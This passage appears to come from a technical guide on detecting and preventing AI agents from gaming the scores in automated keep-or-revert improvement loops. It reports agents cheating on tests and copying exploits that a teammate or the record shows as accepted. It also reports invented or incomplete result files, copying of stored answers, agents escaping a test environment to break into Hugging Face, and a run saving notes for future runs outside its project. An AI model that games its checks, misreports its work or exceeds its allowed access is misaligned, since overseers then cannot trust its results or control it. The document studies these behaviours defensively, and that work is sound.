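The agents in BAITBENCH date from early 2026, and some newer models cheat much less. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where the security startup Gray Swan publishes results from its own tests, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the tracker's results for other models. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 4.1%, Grok 4.7 had 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%.

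These tasks are not keep-or-revert loops, and the definition of cheating is broad. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file another team was still using. The rates are therefore more useful for ranking models than for predicting what will happen in a particular loop. Even a low rate adds up over a long run. If 0.8% of proposals gamed the score, the chance that at least one of 100 proposals did so would be $1 - 0.992^{100}$, or 55%.

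Leading models also cheated in tests on cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs for each of five models. The institute, AISI, also found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time.

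Whether a prohibition works seems to depend on the task and the model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would count as failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. This was a much larger effect than the validity rule had in BAITBENCH. But four models cheated more when told not to, and some of the remaining cheating moved from web searches to probing the test system. A clear rule is easy to add and worth including, but the loop needs other protection too.

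### Agents copy cheating that a system has accepted

A kept exploit can also influence what the agent proposes next. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

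When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. When the record presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents (86%) cheated. This last condition most closely matches a keep-or-revert loop, where each new change starts from code that the loop has already accepted.

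Telling agents how acceptance works can be enough to make them cheat. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group whose instructions lacked that sentence. The instructions for a keep-or-revert loop nearly always contain a similar statement.

Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where nobody marked any submission as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is a problem for loops that keep a detailed record of failures, because an agent that uses the record to avoid repeating bad ideas can also learn an exploit from it. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats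 from the record would help.

Starting a new session seems to reduce cheating by agents that have seen a cheat accepted. Of these agents, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not seen an accepted cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

This result is limited because no honest program could pass all the tests, whereas honest progress is possible in most loops. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

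### Protecting the evaluator and the answers

A read-only evaluator does not prevent agents from using memorised answers or shortcuts in the data, as Codex and BAITBENCH show. It also does not help if the evaluator relies on something the candidate controls. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists examples from research agents, including invented result files and results that omit failures. In one case, a program for running a language model returned meaningless text during the speed test, and its measured speed rose from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second.

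The evaluator should therefore compute the score itself from the program's actual output, check that the output is usable, and treat anything missing as a failure. That last rule would have stopped the broken scoring guide in Wahi's prototype.

Hiding the correct answers removes the easiest thing to memorise, but agents may find them elsewhere. In some of Wahi's early tests, agents found stored results from previous evaluations and copied the expected answers, scoring 47 out of 47 on a set of contract-analysis cases. In a clean environment without file access, the same system scored 32 out of 47 (68.1%). Blocking local files is not enough if the agent has internet access. According to InternetUA, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

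A faulty test case accidentally exposed the copying in Wahi's tests. The case, one of 47, required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No honest analysis would give that answer, so a perfect score proved that something was wrong. Wahi now adds such *canary cases* on purpose. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) uses a related idea to measure cheating. It builds exploits into tasks so that a script can detect when an agent uses them.

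In a keep-or-revert loop, a canary must not count towards the score, or the greedy rule would reward the agent for passing it. If the agent passes it, the loop should stop until somebody has investigated. An agent that copies only some of the answers could still avoid the canary.

### Held-out scoring and isolated runs

Held-out data exposes memorised answers, because they are useless on new examples. It also exposed the shortcuts in BAITBENCH, but only because the researchers had removed them from the hidden set. If the held-out data comes from the same flawed source, the shortcut works there too. Held-out data also doesn't expose an exploit of the evaluator. Wahi's broken scoring guide would have given any new code a 3, and the error might well have looked better there too.

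A small held-out set can miss rare failures or exaggerate them, as the two recordings in the Quran study did. Most of Wahi's held-out sets had only four to eight cases, and Wahi treats them as a warning of possible problems rather than a measurement.

Isolating runs from one another keeps the comparison between them fair. While preparing the second Quran study, Askarbekuly and colleagues found that a Codex run had read earlier logs and a Claude Code run's unfinished solution through the project's shared git database. Claude Code had twice saved notes for "future runs on this repo" in its long-term memory, outside the project folder. The researchers discarded the contaminated runs and gave each new run a separate copy of the project, with a single commit in its history and no held-out data on the disk.

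A separate copy does not cover the agent's own memory or account settings, so somebody has to check those too. It also cannot prevent gaming inside a run. Isolation also prevents the agent from learning from earlier runs, which is often the reason for keeping a log.

Wahi also isolates the models within the loop. One model diagnoses failures, another drafts a change and a third reviews it, but none of them can open files, run tests or apply the change. A coordinating agent does that, and only after mechanical checks that the reviewer cannot overrule. This suits Wahi's system, which makes short edits to a prompt, but a coding agent would be much less useful if it could not run its own code.

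### Reviewing the changes that the loop kept

The remaining defence is to read what the agent did. *Aligning Autoresearch* includes HackBench, a test of whether language models can find gaming in the full transcripts of research agents. It has 169 transcripts from 13 machine-learning tasks. In 41, the agent gamed the score on its own. For the other 128, the researchers had a language model insert an exploit into a real transcript and adjust the later output to match. The median transcript has 264 commands, of which one is part of the exploit.

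The monitoring model has to name the exact commands used in the exploit. *Precision* is the share of the commands it names that belong to the exploit, and *recall* is the share of the exploit's commands that it names. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high. Li and colleagues compute each figure per transcript and then average across transcripts.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
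|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6% | 54.1% | 52.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

Even the best monitor missed more than a quarter of the commands on average. The test also can't measure how often a monitor would falsely flag an honest run, because every transcript contains gaming. For a loop that runs every night, the false alarm rate matters almost as much as the miss rate.

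A keep-or-revert loop leaves a reviewer with fewer changes to read, because only kept changes reach the final program. A person could read Karpathy's 20 kept changes and skip the other 680. Reading only the kept changes would probably have been enough to spot Codex's lists of verse numbers. But some gaming can't be detected from the final code. In BAITBENCH's tasks with random labels, both judges agreed on 41 cases of gaming, and in all of them the evidence was in the agent's history of attempts. The final program looked harmless, but the agent had tried variations until one happened to fit the visible labels.

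Review can also be part of the acceptance rule. Li and colleagues ran a loop in which an agent designs tests for other agents. The score is the average result, out of 100, of one model that attempts the tests, and lower is better because the aim is to make harder tests. Impossible tests would also lower the score, so a language model checks each version for correctness, feasibility and other qualities. In one run, the fifth version had the best score so far, 47.4, but failed the feasibility check. The loop went back to the third version, and by the eighth it had reached 43.5 with every check passed. The same model designed and checked the tests, so it could miss the same flaws in both roles.

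Wahi reports that automatic safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes over about fifty rounds. Six had lowered the score after the reviewing model approved them, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three contained instructions to read files or run commands, two added too many examples, one was the broken scoring guide, and one involved a canary case. The total somewhat overstates the protection. By Wahi's account, a person caught the broken guide after the loop had selected it, and the two changes with too many examples broke a limit stricter than the one in the optimiser's instructions.

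Reviewing changes takes little compute compared with testing them. In one of Wahi's runs, diagnosing failures, drafting a change and reviewing it took about 15,000 tokens, while evaluation took about 45 million. The ratio would be different for a program that a script can score without a language model, but reviewing the few changes that the loop keeps should still be practical.

When a reviewer finds an exploit, reverting that one commit is not enough, because later changes may depend on it and the stored best score still includes the false gain. The loop has to score the repaired version again and use the result as the new score to beat. It should also retest sound changes that lost to the inflated score. The log should record the reversal, though this helps only partly. In Vaid's experiments, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the log recorded that an audit had reversed the acceptance.
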